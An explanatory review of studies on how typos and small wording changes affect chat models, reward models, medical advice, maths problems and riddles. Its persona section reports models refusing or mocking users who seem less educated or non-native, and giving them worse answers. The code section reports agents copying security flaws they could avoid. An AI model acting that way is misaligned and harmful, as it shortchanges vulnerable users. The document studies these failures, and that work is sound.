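| Synonym, 33% | what is the meaning : veronica in english? | A variant of "Virginia" that means "true image" | 42.4 | −0.2% |
| Misspelling, 10% | what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh? | A small village in Serbia | 30.6 | 27.7% |
| Swap, 33% | veronica the is meaning of what in english? | An explanation of the word "what" | 21.5 | 49.2% |

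The first synonym reply gives the same meaning and origin as the clean reply and adds that Veronica can be a surname. It leaves out only a dubious claim that the name is often short for "Veronica Angela" or "Veronica Mary". Many readers would call it the better reply, yet it lost almost a quarter of the score. The second synonym reply wrongly changes the name's origin to Virginia, but its score did not drop.

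Length could explain both scores. The clean reply has 37 words, the first synonym reply 19 and the second 45. Wu and colleagues warn that reward models can overfit to length because people more often prefer the longer reply in the training data. The scores on the Omar Khayyam riddle also fit this explanation. When a synonym changed "scholar" to "historian", Beaver wrote a whole paragraph in the role of the scholar without giving a name, and scored 59.3. In reply to another version it wrote only "Al-Battani", the name of a different mathematician, and scored 25.9. Neither reply solves the riddle, so both would have been marked wrong under the answer key that Wang and colleagues discarded.

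There is also evidence that shorter replies needn't be worse. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with more robust reward models. This cut the replies' length by 40% and raised their win rate on a chat benchmark by 7%.

The harm scores are stranger. The description of the Serbian village scored 32.7 for harm, against 20.2 for the clean reply about the name. The remark about croquet scored 45.3, more than twice as much as the clean reply about computer crime, even though the remark is harmless. The cost model may give high scores to replies that don't fit the prompt.

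This makes the averages for harm hard to interpret. Fine-tuning appeared to make the first Llama family less robust on harm and the Llama2 family more robust. Wang and colleagues concede that their corruptions may not suit a test of harmlessness, since none of them is designed to provoke a harmful reply. The scores may also be unstable. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a Beaver-7B cost model that scored 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 on the same test when only the batch size (the number of texts processed at once) changed.

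### Which prompt the reward model should get

The village reply scored only 1.3 points lower than the shorter, correct reply about the name. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues gave the reward model the corrupted prompt along with each reply. A village called Vejonica looks like a reasonable answer to a question about "vejonica", but it would look absurd as an answer to the clean question about "veronica" and would probably score much lower.

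Here the corrupted prompt probably hid a failure, but it can also make a failure appear where there is none. If a misspelled prompt lowers the score of any reply that follows it, a chat model will lose points even when it gives the same reply it gave to the clean prompt.

The training rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose a reward model adds 10 to the score of every reply whenever the prompt mentions Australia. People only compare replies to the same prompt, so both replies get the extra 10 and the gap between them stays the same. The predictions are just as accurate, so training doesn't penalize the bonus. In general, we can add any function of the prompt, f(x), to the score without changing any prediction. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Auditor* that one family of reward models has such a term in its formula, and that testers can ignore it when they compare replies to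 the same prompt.

TREvaL compares replies to different prompts, so the term doesn't cancel. With y for the clean reply and y′ for the reply to the corrupted prompt, the measured loss contains f(x) − f(x′), which has nothing to do with either reply. (Some developers train reward models on ratings of single replies instead of comparisons. Those ratings do pin down the level of the scores, so the problem should be smaller.)

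The remedy is to score both replies against the clean prompt:

loss = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Both scores now contain the same f(x), which cancels. The clean prompt is also the better standard in principle, because it is the question the user meant to ask. The tester already has the clean prompt, so the change takes no extra work.

Scoring both replies with both prompts would show how much of TREvaL's loss comes from the prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

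| | Clean reply | Reply to the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with the clean prompt | 42 | 40 |
| Scored with the corrupted prompt | 36 | 34 |

TREvaL would compare the scores of 42 and 34 and report a loss of 8 points. But the clean reply also loses 6 points when it is scored with the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one, so the reply to the corrupted prompt is only 2 points worse.

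Scoring against the clean prompt also has drawbacks. A reply that opens with "I assume you mean Veronica" is polite after a typo but odd after a correctly spelled question, and a reward model might give it a lower score. A request for clarification would look pointless, and it can do badly under TREvaL's procedure too. When Llama2-chat-7B received a nearly unreadable question about the "rainbow bridge", where pets are said to go when they die, it apologized and asked what the user meant, and the reply scored 15.8. With a simpler prompt format, the model asked for the correct spelling and then explained how to cross a railroad track, and that reply scored 35. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first reply went on to invent the user's next message, which deserves a low score.

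The corruption also has to preserve the prompt's meaning. "Veronica the is meaning of what in english?" could well be a question about the word "what", and Beaver answered it as one. Scoring that reply against the clean prompt would penalize Beaver for a change in meaning that the tester introduced.

### How reward models react to harmless changes

Even with the right prompt, the scores are useful only if small changes in wording don't change them much. Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They counted how often each model scored the better reply higher, then repeated the test after 28 kinds of change that shouldn't affect the ranking.

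For one of these changes, Wu and colleagues replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard in 30% of the words, in the prompt and in both replies. Eight of the ten models became less accurate, by 2 to 17 percentage points. One didn't change, and one improved by 6 points. Paraphrasing usually lowered accuracy more. The accuracy of Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fell from 92% to 90% with the typos and to 82% with paraphrasing. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some of the loss may come from changes in meaning.

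TREvaL relies on raw scores, which were less stable than the rankings. Wu and colleagues found that some changes barely affected a model's accuracy but moved its raw scores a lot. Part of that movement is legitimate, since a reply with typos is slightly worse, but in TREvaL the tester puts typos only in the prompt.

Zang and colleagues tested that case directly. They used the prediction formula on pairs of replies to chat prompts to calculate each model's confidence in the better reply, for 26 reward models. Then they added typos to the prompts, left the replies unchanged, and calculated the confidence again. Like Rauba and colleagues, they used a permutation test to check whether any change could be due to chance.

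Typos in the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 11 of the 26 models. Adding a meaningless web link to the prompt did so for 13, and replacing words in the replies with synonyms did so for 20. The synonym result matters most for scoring replies against the clean prompt, because a typo often leads a chat model to word the same answer differently, and a reward model that is sensitive to wording may count that as a change in quality.

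Prompt typos had moderate effects. In the worst case, confidence fell on average by 0.39 times the standard deviation of the changes. But this measure can miss the problem that affects TREvaL. If a typo lowers both replies' scores by 10 points, the gap between them stays the same and so does the confidence, but TREvaL would record a 10-point loss.

Neither study included the Beaver reward model, so we don't know how much of TREvaL's reported loss comes from this source. The results vary so much between models that a tester would have to check the one they plan to use. As the previous section described, LLM judges are similarly sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

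Developers can make reward models steadier. Wu and colleagues trained one on replies and paraphrases of them, penalizing it whenever a reply and its paraphrase got different scores. On difficult chat prompts, the changes then lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. It also became more robust to changes it hadn't seen in training. The training lowered its accuracy on the unchanged prompts from 70.6% to 66.4%, but it was still more accurate than the standard model on the changed ones.

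A reward model can also be too stable, since one that gave every reply the same score would pass any test of stability. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at the opposite requirement, that scores should change when the meaning of the prompt does. Given the clean question about Veronica, a reward model that scored the reply about the Serbian village as highly as the reply about the name would fail this requirement.

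### Replies that differ, and replies that improve

Most of TREvaL's faults lie in the percentage, the choice of prompt and the reward model. A tester could fix the first two without running the chat models again, and could check the third against human ratings, as Liu and colleagues did with their judge. The standard that a reply should be as good as the clean reply is sounder than the scores Wang and colleagues used to measure it.

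It also handles random variation better than an equivalence test does. One clean reply is as likely to be better than another as worse, so the gains and losses cancel on average. The tester therefore knows in advance that if typos do nothing, the average loss should be close to zero and people should prefer the clean reply 50% of the time on average.

The comparison still needs enough prompts. If the scores of two replies to the same prompt typically differed by 15 points, the average difference over 1,000 prompts would have a margin of error of about one point. By that estimate, many of the small losses from swaps and synonyms in TREvaL, as well as the small gains, could be due to chance. Llama2-chat-13B scored 62.7 with the mildest swaps and 62.5 without them, a difference too small to be evidence that swapping words helps.

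As with accuracy, a stable average can hide losses for some users, so a tester should also report how many replies became clearly worse.

A quality score can detect losses that an answer key misses. When Beaver was asked the clean question about five tools against computer crime, it listed five, explained each one, and scored 91.7. After a word swap, it again listed five, but described each in only a few words, and scored 40.8. A key that only checks for five sensible tools would pass both replies. Some of the difference may come from the reward model's bias toward longer replies, but a reader who wanted to understand the tools would have reason to prefer the first list.

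The standard also suits open-ended requests, such as the one for a bakery name. The model loses no points for suggesting a different name that is equally good, and it scores higher if the name is better.

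## Patient messages with typos: when the advice changes

A typo that changes a chat model's reply matters more when a patient asks whether to see a doctor than when a baker asks for a name, because a different reply to the patient can mean a missed diagnosis. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tests whether typos and other medically irrelevant changes to a patient's message alter a model's advice. Unlike most robustness tests, this one includes a resampling baseline.

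### Nine changes to a message

The MIT researchers took messages from two collections. OncQA contains cancer cases that GPT-4 generated, each with a short medical record and a question from the patient. The other, r/AskaDocs, contains health questions that people posted on Reddit. After removing cases about conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, the researchers had 61 cases from OncQA and 147 from r/AskaDocs.

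They changed each message in nine ways. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender. Two altered the tone by adding hedges such as "maybe" or "colorful" exclamations such as "wow". The other five replaced periods with exclamation points, put everything in capitals, put everything in lower case, added stray spaces, or added typos.

The typo program inserted or replaced a letter at 3% of positions, but left structured details such as the medication list alone. In one example, a cancer patient with a new rash asks, "gshould I be concerned about somekthing else?" Four of the 30 words in that message contain errors, close to the rate at which accuracy began to fall in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The question is still easy to read, so the typos preserve its meaning. They don't look much like human typos, though, because the program chose letters at random and sometimes put a capital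 in the middle of a word ("feWw").

Four models answered the messages in the role of a doctor: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Each answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then read the replies and recorded, yes or no, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinic or emergency department, and whether they should get a medical resource, such as a lab test or a referral.

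Gourabathina and colleagues calculated three rates for each question:

- Changed advice is the share of cases in which the altered message gets a different answer from the clean one.
- Reduced care is the share in which the answer changes towards less care, for example from "see a doctor" to "stay at home".
- Wrongly reduced care counts only the reductions that clinicians' own answers contradict. Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit ones.

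They reran the clean messages and subtracted the resulting rate from each of the others. The table gives the results for typos, in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both collections. A star marks a statistically significant difference.

| Question | Changed advice | Reduced care | Wrongly reduced care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home? | +7.0 ± 3.2* | +0.96 ± 2.64 | +1.8 ± 1.6* |
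| Visit a clinic? | +3.1 ± 1.4* | +1.9 ± 1.7* | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Get a test or referral? | +0.9 ± 0.7* | −0.6 ± 1.3 | −0.1 ± 0.9 |

Typos changed the models' advice about managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than re-running the prompt did. But reduced care on that question rose by only about one point, and the margin of error includes zero. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the definitions suggest, about six of the seven points were changes towards more care.

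MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that models suggested self-management 7 to 9% more often for all nine kinds of altered message, but in the paper that range describes changed advice in either direction. The claim that typos steer patients away from care has some support in the clinic question, where reduced care rose by 1.9 points, but not in the question about managing at home.

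Some of the other changes reduced care at the home-management level more clearly than typos did. Colorful language changed that advice 12.9 points more often than re-running did, and raised the rate of wrongly reduced care by 5.9 points. Lower case changed advice slightly less often than typos did, but it raised the rate of reduced care by 5.2 points and of wrongly reduced care by 4.6. Many people type everything in lower case, so this may matter more in practice than typos.

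### Unstable advice and worse advice

A patient who gets different advice because of a typo has a reason to distrust the model. But the new advice isn't necessarily worse, since the reply to the message without the typo may have been wrong. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes for 100 patients when typos change the advice for ten of them.

| What the typos do | Changed advice | Reduced care | Wrongly reduced care | Accuracy |
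|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 patients who need a visit lose it, and 5 others who need one gain it | 10% | 5% | 5% | Same |
| 5 who need a visit lose it, and 5 who don't need one lose it too | 10% | 10% | 5% | Same |
| 10 who need a visit lose it | 10% | 10% | 10% | Down 10 points |

In the first row, five patients are worse off, though the patients as a group are not. In the second row, accuracy stays the same but the harm probably grows, since missing a needed visit is usually more dangerous than making an unneeded one. This is a good reason to measure the direction of the errors as well as accuracy.

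However, the first row also shows a weakness in the measure of wrongly reduced care, which counts the patients who lose a visit they need but not those who gain one. Anything that makes a model change its answers more often will therefore raise the measure, even if the changes go equally in both directions. This alone could explain the rise of 1.8 points for typos. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, which fits that explanation. So the study gives good evidence that typos made the advice less stable, but only weak evidence that they made it worse.

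### A drop in diagnostic accuracy

The evidence of worse replies comes from a second experiment, in which the models had to name the disease in 1,333 cases from medical exam questions and dermatology collections. GPT-4 extracted each diagnosis for comparison with the correct one. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the cases were presented as the original case notes, 7.3 as a conversation with one question, 6.5 as a longer conversation, and 7.5 as a summary of the longer conversation.

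These losses are large but oddly uniform. All seven changes in this experiment lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format. Converting the text to lower case, which leaves every letter in place, lowered accuracy about as much as adding typos. The models may be that sensitive to any change, but a flaw in the procedure that affected all the altered text would produce the same pattern.

The conversations raise another doubt. GPT-4 played the patient and answered questions from the case notes in its own words. If the typos were in the notes, as seems likely, GPT-4 would probably have corrected most of them before the other model saw its answers. In that case, it's hard to see why the loss was as large as when the model read the misspelled notes directly.

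The study is also limited because its models are now several generations old and its typos are artificial. Under the prompt for the patient messages, the model could ask for more information if needed, but such a reply doesn't clearly fit a yes-or-no record. A typo that led a model to ask a sensible question could therefore count as changed advice.

An extra run at temperature zero doesn't show clearly how much typos change the advice, because its description and its results are inconsistent. According to the description, typos changed the advice in 24% of cases, on the assumption that clean messages would get the same advice every time. But the results list a 24% rate for clean messages too, and 24.8% for messages with typos on the home-management question, a difference of less than one percentage point.

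### Doctors as a comparison

One objection to all such tests is that changing a message may also change the right advice. Giving both versions to doctors is a good way to check. The same research group did this in two later studies, though neither study included typos.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 medical students. Changes in gender and tone affected the models' recommendations more than the students'. The models also recommended managing at home much less often than the students did.

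*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with ten physicians. On the unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Colorful language lowered GPT-4o's agreement rate by 10.1 points.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same yes-or-no recommendation before and after the change. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers acknowledge that the same recommendation doesn't prove two messages are medically equivalent, but it makes the models' losses harder to attribute to a change in the patient's condition.

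The newer models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and altered messages often made this worse. This is nearly the reverse of the main finding from 2025. The first study's warning against expecting any particular change to shift advice reliably in one direction seems justified. A developer who relied on the 2025 results to correct a 2026 model for recommending too little care might have made it worse.

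Studies that do include typos suggest modest effects, but none repeats the test of advice to patients. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave three language models tasks such as classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about a patient's notes. They added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or removed words. In 56% of the 270 combinations of task, model and change, performance either improved or fell by less than 5%. Removing words reduced performance the most, and typos reduced it the least.

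Where a typo occurs probably matters more than how many there are. A misspelled drug name is more likely to make a question unanswerable than a misspelled "should". *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns doctors' questions into database searches. Abbreviations, brand names and lower case changed the system's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

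### Matching the quality of the prompt

A typo can lower the quality of a reply because the model fails to recognize the word. But a model might also understand a careless prompt and still give a careless reply, because language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and in most text, careless writing is followed by more careless writing.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues found this effect in Codex, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever code it received. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained good code, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The bugs included single-character typos that let a program run but make its answer wrong.

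Chen and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of robustness. If bugs simply confused the model, it would be incapable of writing good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely, because its training data contained plenty of bad code. They proposed calling a model misaligned when it gives reply B although the user would prefer A, provided it meets two conditions:

1. It is capable of giving A.
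2. It is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

The gap in performance between good and buggy prompts grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. They improved less on buggy prompts because they were also better at imitating bugs.

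Codex is obsolete, and developers now train models to carry out requests rather than to continue text, but the habit has survived in some form. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo et al., 2025) tested seven models on completing code at places where programmers had once made a mistake. Of the models' bugs, 44% were identical to the original mistake. Some of this may be memorization rather than imitation, since the old code could have been in the training data.

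Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, avoided that problem by changing the surrounding code themselves. They gave coding agents, which are models that can explore and edit a whole project, two versions of 20 tasks in real software. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and had a security flaw in the other. On average, the rate at which agents wrote secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower in the flawed version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. All five models tested did worse, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

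When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. So they often had the knowledge to do better, which is close to what the Codex definition requires. But the case isn't clear-cut, because programmers usually want new code to match the rest of the project. Matching existing code can also help, since secure examples made the agents' code more secure.

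Untidiness alone does less harm than flaws do. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared clean and messy versions of the same projects over 660 trials with Claude Code. The agent completed as many tasks in the messy versions, though it used somewhat more computation. The messy code still worked correctly, whereas Sun and colleagues' examples contained flaws to copy. A typo in a chat message seems more like untidiness than a flaw, since a misspelled "something" doesn't suggest a wrong diagnosis.

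In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran the closest test for ordinary prompts. They took writing requests that real users had typed in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), based on a rubric for student essays. Then 34 open-weight models replied to a sample of 5,000 translations.

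The models didn't copy misspellings or grammatical errors into their replies, but poorly organized requests with limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same faults. An LLM judge also rated the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5. It received a good translation of the request rather than the version given to the model, which avoids the problem TREvaL had when it scored replies against corrupted prompts.

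Quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points with each one-level improvement in an aspect of the prompt, and mechanics was among the aspects with the larger effects. Going from the worst level to the best takes three steps, so the gain for one aspect would be at most about 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.2 points higher.

Imitation doesn't fully explain these results. A request with weak content may give the model less information to use, and some translations may have lost part of the meaning. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.1 out of 5 for preserving it. The judge's scores also correlated with people's at only 0.55. Still, the results suggest that chat models have mostly stopped copying spelling mistakes, but that how well a prompt is written still affects their responses.

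### Errors as evidence about the writer

A model might also treat errors as a clue to who is writing and adjust its reply to that person. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this more directly by giving GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied the user's level of education and whether they were a native speaker of English.

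On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the prompt had no biography. Accuracy fell less on science questions, and GPT-4's drops there weren't significant. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Some of its refusals mocked the user's supposed way of speaking, and others said the topic was outside the user's experience.

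The models could produce the right answers, since they gave them to other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed.

These models are from 2024, and the biographies were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves that way, although a chat service that remembers past conversations may hold similar information. A model can infer much less about a person from a typo than from a biography. Suppose a fifth of users are non-native speakers and 30% of their messages contain typos, against 15% for everyone else. Only a third of the messages with typos would then come from non-native speakers. The rest would come from native speakers who were hurried, ill or using a small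 keyboard.

Later studies examine how people write rather than the identity they state. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower average accuracy on questions in non-standard dialects of English. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points on MMLU questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English. That selection exaggerates the loss because it excludes questions that the models got wrong in standard English but might have answered correctly in dialect.

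In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money troubles and one by family and tradition. The 12 open models they tested were 9.6 points less accurate on the patients' versions. In one case, a patient denied hallucinating with the words "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most of the models diagnosed a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations. Most chose the right disease when given the clinical version, which said "no hallucinations".

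The patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually added details, so the voice may not be the only cause of the accuracy gap. As a remedy, Singh and colleagues asked each model to rewrite the patient's account as clinical notes and then answer from the notes alone. Among the 11 models that could do this, accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points, and the gap between the voices fell by about half. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke raised accuracy on those versions by only 0.1 points.

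If a model answers correctly after rewriting a prompt itself, it must have been able to understand the original. The same method could test why typos lower accuracy. If a model does better after correcting the spelling itself, at least part of the loss didn't come from unreadable words. Rewriting also has risks, because the models sometimes invented plausible details, and a model could confidently correct "Austraia" to the wrong country before it begins to answer.

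### Simpler words, same content

Adapting to the writer can be appropriate. Doctors choose plainer words for patients who seem to struggle with medical terms, and they check that the patient has understood. If a message suggests that its writer finds English difficult, short sentences may help them more than a technical paragraph. An equivalence test that penalized such a reply would be too strict.

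Spelling can occasionally affect what advice is right. Someone who suddenly can't write properly may be having a stroke, so a message that becomes garbled halfway through could be a reason to recommend urgent help. But stray letters in an otherwise lucid question about a rash give no such reason, and the advice should depend on the rash.

Simpler replies often contain less information. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this with 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. They wrote each question in many versions, some with accurate medical terms and clear structure, others in vaguer everyday language. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An LLM judge scored each reply against a checklist of what a patient would need to know, without penalizing plain wording.

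All the models answered all the questions, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. But the vaguer versions of the questions consistently got less complete replies, with fewer concrete next steps and less advice on when to see a doctor, even though the people writing them most needed that advice.

Xu and colleagues then added an instruction to keep the medical content the same for everyone while adapting the wording. This reduced the loss of information for most of the models, by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a model can use plain language without leaving out content. Their questions varied in vocabulary and structure, not spelling, so we don't yet know how much information models leave out because of typos alone.

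The loss can be much larger when a system relies on the user to describe the problem. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested a tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. Its top search result was correct for 81.9% of simulated patients with good health literacy and 47.6% of those with limited health literacy. Some of those patients may have left out information the tool needed, in which case it would be better to ask for it.

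Even a small average loss of accuracy from typos can be unfair, because some people make far more typos than others. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo. Suppose a typo lowers the accuracy of a reply by 5 points. If 14% of messages contain one, average accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, which a developer could easily overlook. But for a user with dyslexia or a tremor, whose messages nearly all contain typos, accuracy falls by close to 5 points.

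## MATH-Perturb: small edits that should change the answer

Training a model to ignore small changes to a prompt could help people who make many typos, but the model would give wrong answers if it also ignored small changes that alter the question. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond correctly to such changes in maths problems.

### Two edits to the same problem

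MATH-Perturb starts with 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. The original solution method still works on the simple version, usually with different numbers, but not on the hard version. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't pass by repeating a memorized answer.

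In one of the original problems, the solver must find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the seats are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the solver must find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The seats must still be consecutive, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of those 10, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

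Another edit changed some of the numbers in a problem and replaced "find all integer values" with "find the smallest integer value". In a quarter of its attempts, OpenAI's o1-mini worked out the values correctly but listed all of them instead of giving only the smallest.

The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
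| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edit lowered these models' scores by at most about 6 points, and the hard edit lowered them by 14 to 28. Much of the larger drop occurred because the new problems are harder, not because the models overlooked the edit. From 20 errors where a model failed the hard version but had solved an easier one, Huang and colleagues estimated that o1-mini made about 40% of its mistakes by carrying over something from the familiar problem, and Claude about 25%. These rough figures suggest that the models could often do the maths but answered the wrong question.

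These scores are out of date. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard for a sample of the same benchmark, no longer adds new models because the best ones get nearly everything right. The top score in January 2026 was 96.4%. Current models would probably solve most of the hard edits too.

Missing information seems to be harder for models to notice than changed numbers. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 on altered school maths problems in Bangla. The best of them solved more than 85% of the problems with new numbers, but none got more than 32% right after a change labeled "critical thinking". In GSM-Plus, the English benchmark that GSM-Plus-BN follows, that change removes a fact the problem needs, and the right reply points out the gap instead of silently filling it with a plausible number.

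### Riddles without the trick

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind on questions that need hardly any calculation. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. In another riddle, the year ends on December 31st and the question is "what is the end of Christmas?", to which the answer is the letter S. Changing "what" to "when" makes the answer December 25.

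| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| 100 people | 50.5 | 80.5 |

In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles almost word for word as Claude Opus 4.6, and it still answered most of the altered ones correctly, so a model that has memorized a riddle can still detect a change to it.

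The test was somewhat unfair to the models. Asking "How is this possible?" about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday is odd and suggests a trick. The instructions also required one definitive answer, so a model couldn't easily give the literal answer and mention the famous riddle. Extended reasoning might have helped the models, but they answered without it. Still, people got the same odd questions and mostly took them at face value.

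The evidence on whether reasoning helps isn't encouraging, though it comes from older models. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 80 puzzles to make them trivial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 73% of them with reasoning off and 53% with it on. Qwen3-32B solved 68% with it off and 37% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found that prompts asking for structured thinking improved results on 149 variants of classic puzzles, but the models still did worse than on the originals.

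The models' written reasoning in Jang and colleagues' study shows how some of the mistakes happen. One prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi (a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs). The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In a puzzle about a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, a model changed "permanently" to "temporarily", which turned the puzzle into the familiar problem of counting their descendants.

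This is error correction applied to a prompt that had no error. A model that reads "Wat" as "What" replaces an unlikely word with a likely one. It does the same when it replaces "permanently" with "temporarily", but here the user chose the unlikely word deliberately. Not every failure works this way, since a model that recites the answer to a famous riddle may never have detected the change, though the result is the same for the user.

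Telling the model that there are no typos helped only a little. On altered competition problems, three versions of this hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 73% on the original problems.

The rest of the prompt can also give a model good reason to suspect a mistake. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming exercises and swapped words such as "max" for their opposites. They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original exercise. In 54% of cases the program failed, which they counted as adapting to the change. That count is generous, because 8% to 15% of programs failed even when the exercise was unaltered. But the prompt still contained the original function name. If a description asks for the minimum profit and the function is called `maxProfit`, a programmer might reasonably conclude that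 the description is wrong. When the function had a neutral name, about 66% of the programs failed the original tests.

### Typos that make another word

A real-word typo is an accidental edit of the same kind. It turns one correctly spelled word into another, so a spell-checker won't flag it, and a model has to rely on the rest of the message to detect the typo and choose the best reply.

| Prompt | Possible slip | What a good reply does |
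|---|---|---|
| "Does this regression show a casual effect?" | "causal" | Discusses causal effects without comment, since "casual" makes no sense here |
| "My blood pressure is 185/115. How do I treat hypotension?" | "hypertension" | Says that this reading is high, not low, and urges the user to get medical advice promptly |
| "What should I eat if I have hypothyroidism?" | "hyperthyroidism" | Answers as typed, but mentions that this means an underactive thyroid |
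| "The nurse said I should not take the second tablet. Is that normal?" | "now" | Says which instruction it has understood and suggests confirming it with the nurse |

The third prompt shows no sign of an error, and most people who type it will mean what they typed, so asking all of them whether they meant "hyper" would be tiresome. Putting the term into plain words takes up almost no space, and a user with an overactive thyroid would probably notice the mismatch. Restating the question's details also works for dates, quantities and places. For example, "The capital of Austria is Vienna" is a safer reply than just "Vienna".

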